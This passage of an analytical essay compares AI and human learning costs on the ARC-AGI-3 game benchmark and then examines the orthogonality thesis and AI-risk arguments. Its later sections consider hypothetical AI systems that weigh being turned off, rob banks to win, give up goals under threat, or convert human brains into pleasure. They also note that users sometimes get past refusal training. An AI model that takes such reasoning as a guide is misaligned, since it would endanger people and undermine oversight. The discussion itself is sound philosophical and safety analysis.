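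The experiment still helps us judge whether the comparison with people is fair. People saw a picture, while the official harness gave models the same picture as rows of numbers, although ARC Prize says that both received identical information. Switching to images more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score when it had few other aids, but made little difference with the rest of the harness in place. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions in which they played. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

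Models could also have an advantage, because the participants had no notepad and Astra could refer to its own text. ARC Prize found that Astra kept its notes in a compact algebraic shorthand. In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols in a maze game with guards. A person who already knew how to program might have used fewer actions with the same tools.

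### Who the human baseline describes

Few individuals could solve all of the games, but people as a group can, because ARC Prize used a game only if at least two people had independently finished all its levels. It revised or dropped the games that turned out too hard.

On the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and solved the game in 145 of them, or 42%. Success rates varied widely between games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did, though at least eight of the other twelve completed six or more of its nine levels.

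The public data contradict Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90%. In a game with eight levels, five of the ten players finished. The others completed seven, six, six, five and no levels. Even with perfect efficiency on every level they completed, the ten players would have averaged at most 74%, because unfinished levels score zero.

The median for each level leaves out everyone who didn't finish it. If only four of ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-fastest of those four, and most of the ten did worse than that. The average practice time of the chess masters in Buenos Aires has the same flaw. ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person, but the standard it beat on most levels was more demanding than that.

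But the participants had little reason to limit their actions, because ARC Prize paid them an extra $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, so trying something is often quicker than thinking about it. The human baseline for the 25 public games adds up to 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game. Successful attempts across all the candidate games had a median length of 8.1 minutes, which suggests that players often took more than one action a second. A model can reason at length before each action, and the score doesn't count that reasoning. People might well have used fewer actions if ARC Prize had paid them to.

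The 30-minute limit and the long sessions may also have lowered some players' scores. Someone who gave up on her ninth game may have been tired, or may have wanted to earn another $5 on an easier one. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but the 42% still measures what people did in one session, not the most they could have learned.

### What each game cost

Learners use other resources besides actions. ARC Prize reports the total cost of running Astra on the semi-private games, which can be divided by 55 to get the cost per game. For people, ARC Prize reports both the payment for a session and the cost of the energy their brains used, assuming 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

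| What the tester counts | Cost per attempted game |
| --- | --- |
| Astra, Standard harness, 62.7% | $475 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter harness, 99.9% | $342 |
| Payment to a person, before bonuses | $12.78 |
| Electricity equivalent to the person's brain energy | $0.00067 |

Astra's cheaper run therefore cost 27 times as much per game as a person's time, but people often fail. If they solved the semi-private games as often as the public ones, ARC Prize would pay about $30 in fees for each solved game, plus the $5 bonus, and Astra would be roughly ten times as expensive per solved game. The real difference may be smaller, since the semi-private games are harder.

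Running Astra costs about 500,000 times as much as the electricity for a human brain. ARC Prize considers the brain's energy a closer comparison than the payment to a human participant, because most of that payment is for the person's time and willingness to take part. But the price of running Astra, like the price of training a model, presumably covers more than energy. A fair comparison would use the electricity for both, but ARC Prize doesn't report how much Astra used.

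With the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 to run without reasoning and $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting, which also gave a much better score. This is probably because a model that doesn't reason has to take many more turns, and each turn costs money. The human players could act before thinking because their moves cost almost nothing.

### Whether the games were new to the models

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning only if the models haven't already practised on something very similar. The two earlier benchmarks in the series, which use coloured-grid puzzles, give some reason to suspect that they have. In a test on one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

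A developer could train on similar games without seeing the private ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggested that the company might have used similar puzzles for reinforcement learning. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did only about as well as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 described the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

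Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his results can't show what Anthropic did. ARC Prize attributed the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. Both could be partly right, because a model may learn to reason better by practising on puzzles. The same uncertainty applies to Astra.

If a developer did buy thousands of practice games that helped only with games like those in the test, the practice games would be part of the cost of learning to play the test games. Counting only the actions in the final test would then make the model look like a much better learner than it is. The participants also had some preparation of this kind. Many had presumably played video games since childhood, and ARC Prize did not exclude those who had.

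### How people and models work out the rules

Action counts measure how much experience a player needed, but not how the player used it. Liu and colleagues asked paid participants to think aloud as they played the public games. They kept 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with published records of AI systems, mainly 119 completed games by models with harnesses.

Both people and AI systems relied on what they already knew. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from a Mario game, tried it and found that it wasn't. An AI system compared another game to peg solitaire. People made such comparisons in 26% of their games and AI systems in 22%, so earlier games still influenced both groups even though these games left out keys and ladders.

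After a rule first came into effect, the models took an average of 24 actions to show that they had identified it, while people took 91. Once they had identified all the main rules of a level, the models needed another 49 actions to finish it, compared with 95 for people. So only part of the models' advantage comes from learning faster, and the rest comes from executing a plan in fewer moves.

The figure of 91 actions may overstate how long people take to learn. Someone can understand a rule some time before saying it aloud, and Liu and colleagues told participants that a detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly. A language model also wrote most of the annotations, though a check of 100 judgements about when players recognised a rule found three errors.

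People explored without a theory more often than the models did. When people were looking for information, 41% of their actions were attempts at something unfamiliar to see what would happen, compared with 11% for the models. People also tended to describe rules more loosely. A participant might say that an enemy followed her, while a model might record the enemy's exact route and how many moves it took to return. Loose descriptions appeared in half of the human games and a seventh of the models' games. A rough rule may be the better choice for someone who can't remember dozens of coordinates, and it may also work better in a world too complicated to describe exactly.

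Other games give similar results. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, using their harness, did better than novice players on 34 browser games from the GameWorld collection and better than the median player on ten from AI GameStore. These were ordinary browser games, so the model may already have known the rules of some. In *Learn2Play Bench*, where the rules contradicted common sense, the best AI systems needed about as many rounds as good students.

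### Learning the rules and mastering the skill

ARC Prize says that Astra has passed ARC-AGI-3's test, but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill that a person can learn, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to deal with. Matching people on 55 of these short games is good evidence that a system can learn short games, but not that it can learn every skill a person can.

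A successful human attempt took about eight minutes, while the masters in Buenos Aires had practised chess for an average of 11,053 hours, about 82,000 times as long. If an AI system learned a game in half as many actions as a person, that would give little reason to expect it to learn chess in half as many games. As the power-law and exponential curves showed, two learners can look the same early on and later need very different amounts of practice.

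Chess and ARC-AGI-3 also require different kinds of learning. Liu and colleagues counted 320 rules that players need to complete the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, or about 13 per game. Learning the rules is the part of chess most like ARC-AGI-3, and a beginner can do it in an afternoon. A master spends the rest of their practice learning tens of thousands of patterns that make the search for a good move manageable. A model can write 13 rules in a short note and read it before every move. Doing the same with 50,000 patterns would require reading an enormous amount of text, so the model might have to change its weights or find the patterns some other way.

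The games also leave out much of what makes a skill like the violin slow to learn. A violinist has to move her fingers precisely and in time, and she can't stop to think between notes. The controls in ARC-AGI-3 are simple on purpose, and players can take as long as they like over each turn. A test that lasts a few minutes also doesn't show whether a learner still has the skill a year later, or whether it interferes with other skills.

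A longer test on an equally unfamiliar task would answer more of these questions, but paying the human participants would be very expensive. At ARC Prize's rate of $115 for 90 minutes, paying one person to practise an invented game for as long as the average master had practised chess would cost about $847,000, and the practice would take more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

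## Judging whether equal learning costs make a system a general pursuer of goals

Suppose someone pays for this long test and several others like it. An AI system masters the invented game, then chess, the violin and organic chemistry, each time needing no more hours, attempts or money than a person does. Most people would call it generally intelligent. It might still not be a general pursuer of goals, meaning an agent that can become effective at whatever goal someone gives it, using a practical amount of time, attempts and money.

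### The argument from parity

The case for treating the system like a person goes as follows:

1. People count as generally intelligent.
2. Their generality lies in their ability to learn, since they have to pay largely anew for each distant skill.
3. A system that can learn the same range of skills at equal or lower cost has the ability that makes people general.
4. So the system counts as generally intelligent too.
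5. An agent that is general in this sense can become effective at whatever goal someone gives it.

Steps 1 to 4 show only that the system is on a par with people. Concluding that it is a general pursuer of goals also requires step 5, which is a claim about people as much as about machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who side with LeCun against Hassabis, reject step 1. They think those who call humans general confuse two ideas. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk and think abstractly. The other is that humanity as a whole can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They call both ideas circular, because each defines generality by what people can do and then uses people as the model of it. This objection only slightly weakens the parity argument, because anyone who dislikes the word "general" can replace it with "as adaptable as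 people", and step 4 still follows. But someone who thinks people are specialised has no reason to accept step 5.

Step 2 is too strong. A man who lost the ability to form lasting memories could still hold a conversation, cook a meal and calm a crying child, and few people would say that he had no general intelligence left. So some of what we call generality consists of skills a person already has. But he could not take up the violin or train for a new job, which is why the ability to learn matters more over a lifetime. Existing skills and the ability to learn are also hard to separate, since a violin teacher can teach only someone who already understands speech.

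The difficulty with step 3 is that a tester can try only some of the skills in the range. Two learners might match on every skill in the test for different reasons and then differ on the next one. If a system would fail to match the human cost for a share *f* of the skills, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen ones is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

The chance that a system passes *n* randomly chosen skills despite failing at a fraction *f* of the range falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A system that passed 55 random skills could still fail at about 5% of the range, and a tester would need about 300 skills to bring that down to 1%. The calculation holds only if the tester draws the skills at random, and nobody has yet tested people or machines that way.

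### Skills that people chose for themselves

Chess is not representative of all possible goals. People invented it and kept it for centuries partly because they can learn it and go on improving. Musical instruments, too, must be playable with two hands to attract pupils, and science students likewise look for problems they have some chance of solving. ARC Prize made this kind of selection explicit when it dropped every game that fewer than two people had finished.

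Human learning costs therefore come mostly from activities that suit human learners. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt very well to tasks like those that mattered in evolution and badly to many others. They give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark but people can't do well.

One reply is that this bias helps people, so a system that matches them at chess and the violin has done so where they have the advantage. That would be impressive in a learner whose preparation involved nothing human, but it is less so in a language model, which was trained on chess books and violin manuals and probably also learns most easily what people write about. A test on human activities could then make both people and the model look more general than they are.

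Another reply is that parity doesn't require arbitrary goals. If people are general despite having tried only goals that suit them, the same standard should apply to the system. This defends step 4 well but doesn't support step 5. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid step 5 because their definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence deliberately excludes a potentially infinite number of useless tasks. That exclusion is sensible for engineers, but by most people's standards it would cover Bostrom's example of a strange final goal, counting the grains of sand on an island. A system could meet their definition and be hopeless at a useless task that people can't do either.

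### Drawing goals by lot

To test step 5, someone would have to measure learning costs on goals that nobody chose for being learnable. Completely random goals wouldn't work, because almost all of them have no pattern to learn. Instead, a tester could write long lists of things to measure, directions to push them in and restrictions to obey, and combine items from these lists at random. This could produce goals that have no teachers, textbooks or champions, such as getting as many strangers as possible to hum the same tune without speaking to them, or keeping twenty snails evenly spread over a garden wall.

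The tester would have to discard impossible goals, such as Yudkowsky's example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. But she should not discard a goal just because people failed at it, as that would bring the bias back. She could keep any goal on which a person, the AI system or a program written specially for that goal made measurable progress.

She would also need to choose a target skill level, and no rating list exists for a goal like spreading snails. For half of the goals, she could use the level that the median paid volunteer reaches after 100 hours and measure how much practice the system needs to match it. For the other half, she could use the level that the system reaches within a fixed budget and measure how much practice people need. If each side needed far more practice to meet the other's standards than its own, people and the system would be general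 over different ranges of goals.

Suppose the system needs half as much practice as people to learn chess, but ten times as much for the snails. Much of its advantage in chess would then come from what it had absorbed from human culture. If it needed about half as much practice as people for both, step 5 would be more plausible. This test would still be somewhat biased, because people wrote the lists. It would also stop working once a developer had trained a system on thousands of similar combinations.

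### Goals that an average hides

A low average learning time can hide a few skills that take very long to learn. Suppose a person needs 5,000 hours to learn each of ten skills, while a system needs the equivalent of 1,000 hours for nine of them and 30,000 for the tenth. The system's average is lower, at 3,900 hours, but with a limit of 20,000 hours per skill, the person can learn all ten and the system only nine. A tester should therefore report both the average and the share of skills that each learner can master within a stated limit.

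Goldfeder and colleagues give some reason to expect gaps of this kind. They cite results from computer science showing that even simple kinds of planning problem can become intractable in the worst case. A specialist can avoid this by limiting the situations and goals it handles. But a worst-case result doesn't show how often the worst case comes up, so it can't establish that a general learner would fail at many goals that people care about.

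People have gaps in their abilities too. Some of the chess players in Buenos Aires were still rated below 2200 after 25,000 hours of practice. If "whatever goal" allows no exceptions, then no person is a general pursuer of goals. A fair definition has to allow a machine about as many exceptions as it allows people.

### Goals that allow no practice

A low learning cost doesn't help when there is no chance to learn, as when a town has an hour to prepare for a flood or engineers have only one spacecraft to land. Suppose one learner succeeds on 20% of first attempts and on 95% after fifty tries, while another succeeds on 60% of first attempts but needs 500 tries to reach 95%. The first learns far faster, but the second is three times as likely to succeed when a single failure is final.

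Achieving such goals depends on what the learner can already do and on what carries over from other skills. Sometimes a learner can practise on a substitute, as pilots do when they rehearse an engine failure in a simulator. But someone has to understand the situation well enough to build the substitute, which is hardest when the situation is new.

When the problem is only a short deadline, software has an advantage. A program that plays thousands of games at once can get through years of practice in an hour. But it can't speed up events outside the computer. A farmer with one harvest a year can learn from about forty in a career. A system that managed 1,000 fields would have 1,000 results after the first season, but it would still have to wait for the season to end.

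People also do badly at goals they can't practise, so these cases don't refute the parity argument. They do show that equal learning costs are not enough for step 5. Two systems with identical learning costs could differ greatly in how often they succeed on a first attempt, so a tester would have to measure that separately.

### Being able to learn and being willing to

Hardly anyone spends 10,000 hours on an arbitrary aim. No one has mastered spreading snails over a wall, for example, but that is more likely because nobody has cared to try than because people can't learn it.

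Armstrong separates ability from willingness with the example of a gunman who forces someone to do what he wants. The victim's final goal is to avoid being shot, but he works hard at the details of the gunman's plans, and the gun hasn't changed his intelligence. Similarly, people who need money will take jobs walking other people's dogs, pushing buttons in a fixed order or writing emotional press releases they don't believe. People will therefore do far more kinds of things as a means to something else than they want for their own sake. Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips relies on the same distinction.

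These examples make it plausible that people could try to learn almost anything, but they don't show that people would learn it at the usual cost. The best violin students practised for four to five hours a day at something they had presumably chosen, and that kind of practice takes concentration. Someone who practised only out of fear or for money might put in the same hours and learn less. To measure the learning cost of an arbitrary goal, a tester would have to find out how much boredom adds to it.

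A tester can mistake an AI system's refusal for inability. Developers train models to turn down some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and a refusal doesn't show how easily the model could learn the skill. The tester could use a harmless goal that needs similar skills, and record a failure only if the system has tried.

### Seven skills in a working life

At the average chess master's rate, the chess player's 60,000 hours of practice would be enough for five skills. Someone who practised full-time would do only slightly better. Forty years at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week come to 80,000 hours, which is enough for

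80,000 / 11,053 ≈ 7.2

or seven skills in a working life. She would have to live on something other than her wages, and like the older pianists she would need to keep practising the skills she already had.

Many human goals need more skills than that. A goal that required twelve distant skills at this level would take one person 132,636 hours, or about 66 years of full-time practice, while twelve people could learn one skill each in five and a half years. The breadth we admire in people therefore belongs partly to groups, and an individual draws on it by asking others, hiring them or reading their work.

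Some arguments for human generality are about groups. Armstrong treats a society as a single agent in one of his arguments for the orthogonality thesis. He writes that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that there is some goal that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve. That is hard to believe, but a society could achieve a goal that none of its members could achieve alone.

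Steps 1 to 4 should therefore compare one copy of a system with one person, and a large collection of specialised systems with a group such as a company or a university. A company's whole collection of systems would have a broader range of skills than the violin student, just as the student's orchestra would.

### One copy learns and the others receive the skill

People and programs differ most in how a skill spreads. If 1,000 people want to learn something that takes 11,053 hours, each of them has to practise, for a total of about 11 million hours. With software, as in the example of the insurance claims, only one copy has to learn. Even if that copy needed 100 times as much practice as a person, the total for 1,000 copies would be about 1.1 million hours, a tenth of the human total. A system could therefore fail the test of equal learning cost when compared with one person but pass it easily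 when many copies are compared with as many people.

Teaching one copy of an AI system many skills is harder than making many copies with the same skill. Goldfeder and colleagues describe negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's limited capacity and training on one makes the network worse at another. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each request to a specialised part of the network. A developer could also keep a separate copy for each skill and let the copies pass work to one another. This system would not be limited to seven skills, but it would resemble a society more than a person with many talents.

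Copying also doesn't help with a goal that no copy has learned to achieve yet. Something still has to do all the learning the first time, and a general pursuer of goals has to be able to deal with new goals. A large library of skills lets a system do more without further learning and makes new goals rarer. That may be very valuable to the system's owner, but it doesn't make the system a better learner.

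### What the orthogonality thesis needs from the comparison

The parity argument is about what a system can become good at, while the orthogonality thesis is about which goals can go with intelligence, so a result that supports one doesn't automatically support the other.

The weak form hardly depends on the comparison. As one commenter on Millidge's post noted, it requires only that an intelligent agent with the goal is physically possible. A brilliant paperclip-maker would satisfy it even if it had taken ten million hours to learn to make paperclips, or if its designers had built in the whole skill.

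The strong form needs much more. Learning to serve a goal should cost no more than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. Here are invented results for two systems, in hours or their equivalent:

| Goal | People | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 |

If human hours are a fair measure of difficulty, A fits the strong form, because it always needs half as much as people do. B needs a tenth as much as people for one goal and twenty times as much for another, so the amount it needs depends on something besides difficulty. But human hours may not be a fair measure, for the same reason that chess may not be a fair sample.

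B alone would not refute the strong form, because Yudkowsky's claim covers the whole range of possible designs, and he accepts that some designs suit only some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, can only pursue goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily alter it to pursue the goal of making large diamonds exist.

A's results would not be enough to prove the strong form of the thesis either. They would show how well A learns to serve goals that someone gives it, whereas the strong form is about agents that want something, such as paperclips, for its own sake. Yudkowsky adds that it would count against the thesis if such an agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept wanting paperclips. An agent facing 11,053 hours of practice must still want the result at the end, and a tester who records only learning costs would not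 know why an agent gave up.

Whether an agent can keep a goal may also depend on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) therefore divides the thesis differently. The strong version says that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version says only that each such pair is compatible in some environment. Häggström (2021) gives an example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip-maker and offers to build 10^17 paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip-maker refuses, the more powerful AI will destroy it, along with any paperclips it finds. The paperclip-maker works out that accepting leads to more paperclips,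 so it gives up its goal. Learning costs also depend on the environment, since the violin student would need many more hours without a teacher. A tester's results therefore apply only to conditions like those of the test.

The argument that AI could be dangerous relies on a weaker claim than either form of the thesis. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), it needs the premise that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. Armstrong likewise falls back on the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals, and thinks this keeps nearly all of the thesis's practical importance. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for showing that hostile goals are possible and then treating them as likely. A comparison of learning costs can't justify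 that step, because it measures how easily a system could learn to serve a goal, not how likely the system is to have it.

### Goals that come with human culture

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He starts by explaining why searching for an answer requires heuristics. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, far too many to score.

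Heylighen thinks hill-climbing is about the only heuristic that works in every domain. A system that uses it repeatedly takes whichever next step looks like an improvement, so it must judge each small step long before the final result. He says evolution gave animals many such judgements, including a dislike of bitter food, which is often poisonous. Language models get theirs from human writing. They continue a text in a way people would find plausible, and people usually want an answer to be both correct and decent.

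Heylighen sees zero probability that a language model asked to plan the largest possible output of paperclips would suggest using human bodies as raw material. Forcing the model to consider only paperclips would make it less intelligent, because it would lose the learned judgements that keep its search manageable.

He is probably right that learning from people affects what a model treats as a sensible next step. This is also a reason to expect higher learning costs for strange goals, which the lottery of goals could check. But he uses "values" in two senses. A chess program that gives a queen nine points uses that value to guide its search, not to judge right and wrong. An agent needs many such guides to make paperclips well. It doesn't follow that they must include a concern for people, or that an agent without that concern would have to search every possibility.

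Heylighen also describes how criminals and terrorists might ask a model to help them build a bomb or write a blackmail note. He wants developers to train models to refuse, and admits that users can sometimes get round this training. The training would be much less necessary if models were competent only at pursuing decent goals. Human writing contains murder mysteries, war plans and confidence tricks, and a model that has learned to continue all of them can probably help with more goals than its usual answers suggest. Heylighen says a language model takes its goals from whoever is using it. Such a model is fairly close to a general pursuer of goals, although it has strong tendencies in how it pursues them.

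### Whether the risk argument uses two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection. They say the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

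Müller and Cannon take intelligence in the first premise to be general, like a person's but greater. In the second it is instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A chess program has a great deal of instrumental intelligence, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and is not a danger to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that its opponent has a bank account or that someone could turn it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who keeps deciding which battle matters and may choose to lose one. If an AI system can widen its frame far enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, they ask why it would not go on to consider that some things matter more than winning.

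Häggström answers that a system that wants only to win at Go could wonder whether it should want something else and still decide against it. The system has to judge the alternatives somehow, and its only standard is the number of games won. By that standard, changing its goal is usually a mistake. He sees no need for a second notion of intelligence, because all the reasoning in these examples serves one goal or another.

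Both premises could define intelligence as the ability to learn. A system with meta-level generality can learn about banks, power stations and people, so it isn't limited to a narrow domain such as chess. It can also learn what people consider right, which has a learning cost just as organic chemistry does. But it can learn this without being moved by it, as a student can get top marks in a course on a religion's moral law without obeying that law. On this reading, the two premises are compatible, and the charge of ambiguity fails.

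Müller and Cannon observe that people reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. A system with the ability that makes people general might do the same. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, and that a superintelligent system would know. He offers no evidence for this beyond familiar human experience. Practice may also change what a learner wants, as when someone takes up the violin to please her parents and comes to love it. Armstrong writes that an agent working under threat will soon adopt the goals it has to serve, if it is anything like a person. Neither example suggests that the new goals would be kinder, since the agent adopts whatever goals its work served.

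Häggström accepts that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to obey. He doubts this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but admits that his own reasoning takes stable final goals for granted, and so partly assumes what it is meant to show. He credits Armstrong with a possibility between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis, in which an agent that keeps reflecting ends up with one of a limited number of goals. Its designers would then have to find out which starting points lead to goals that people find acceptable.

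Even the Tall Order might not protect people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world where the objectively right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible. A system that discovered this would have a moral reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.
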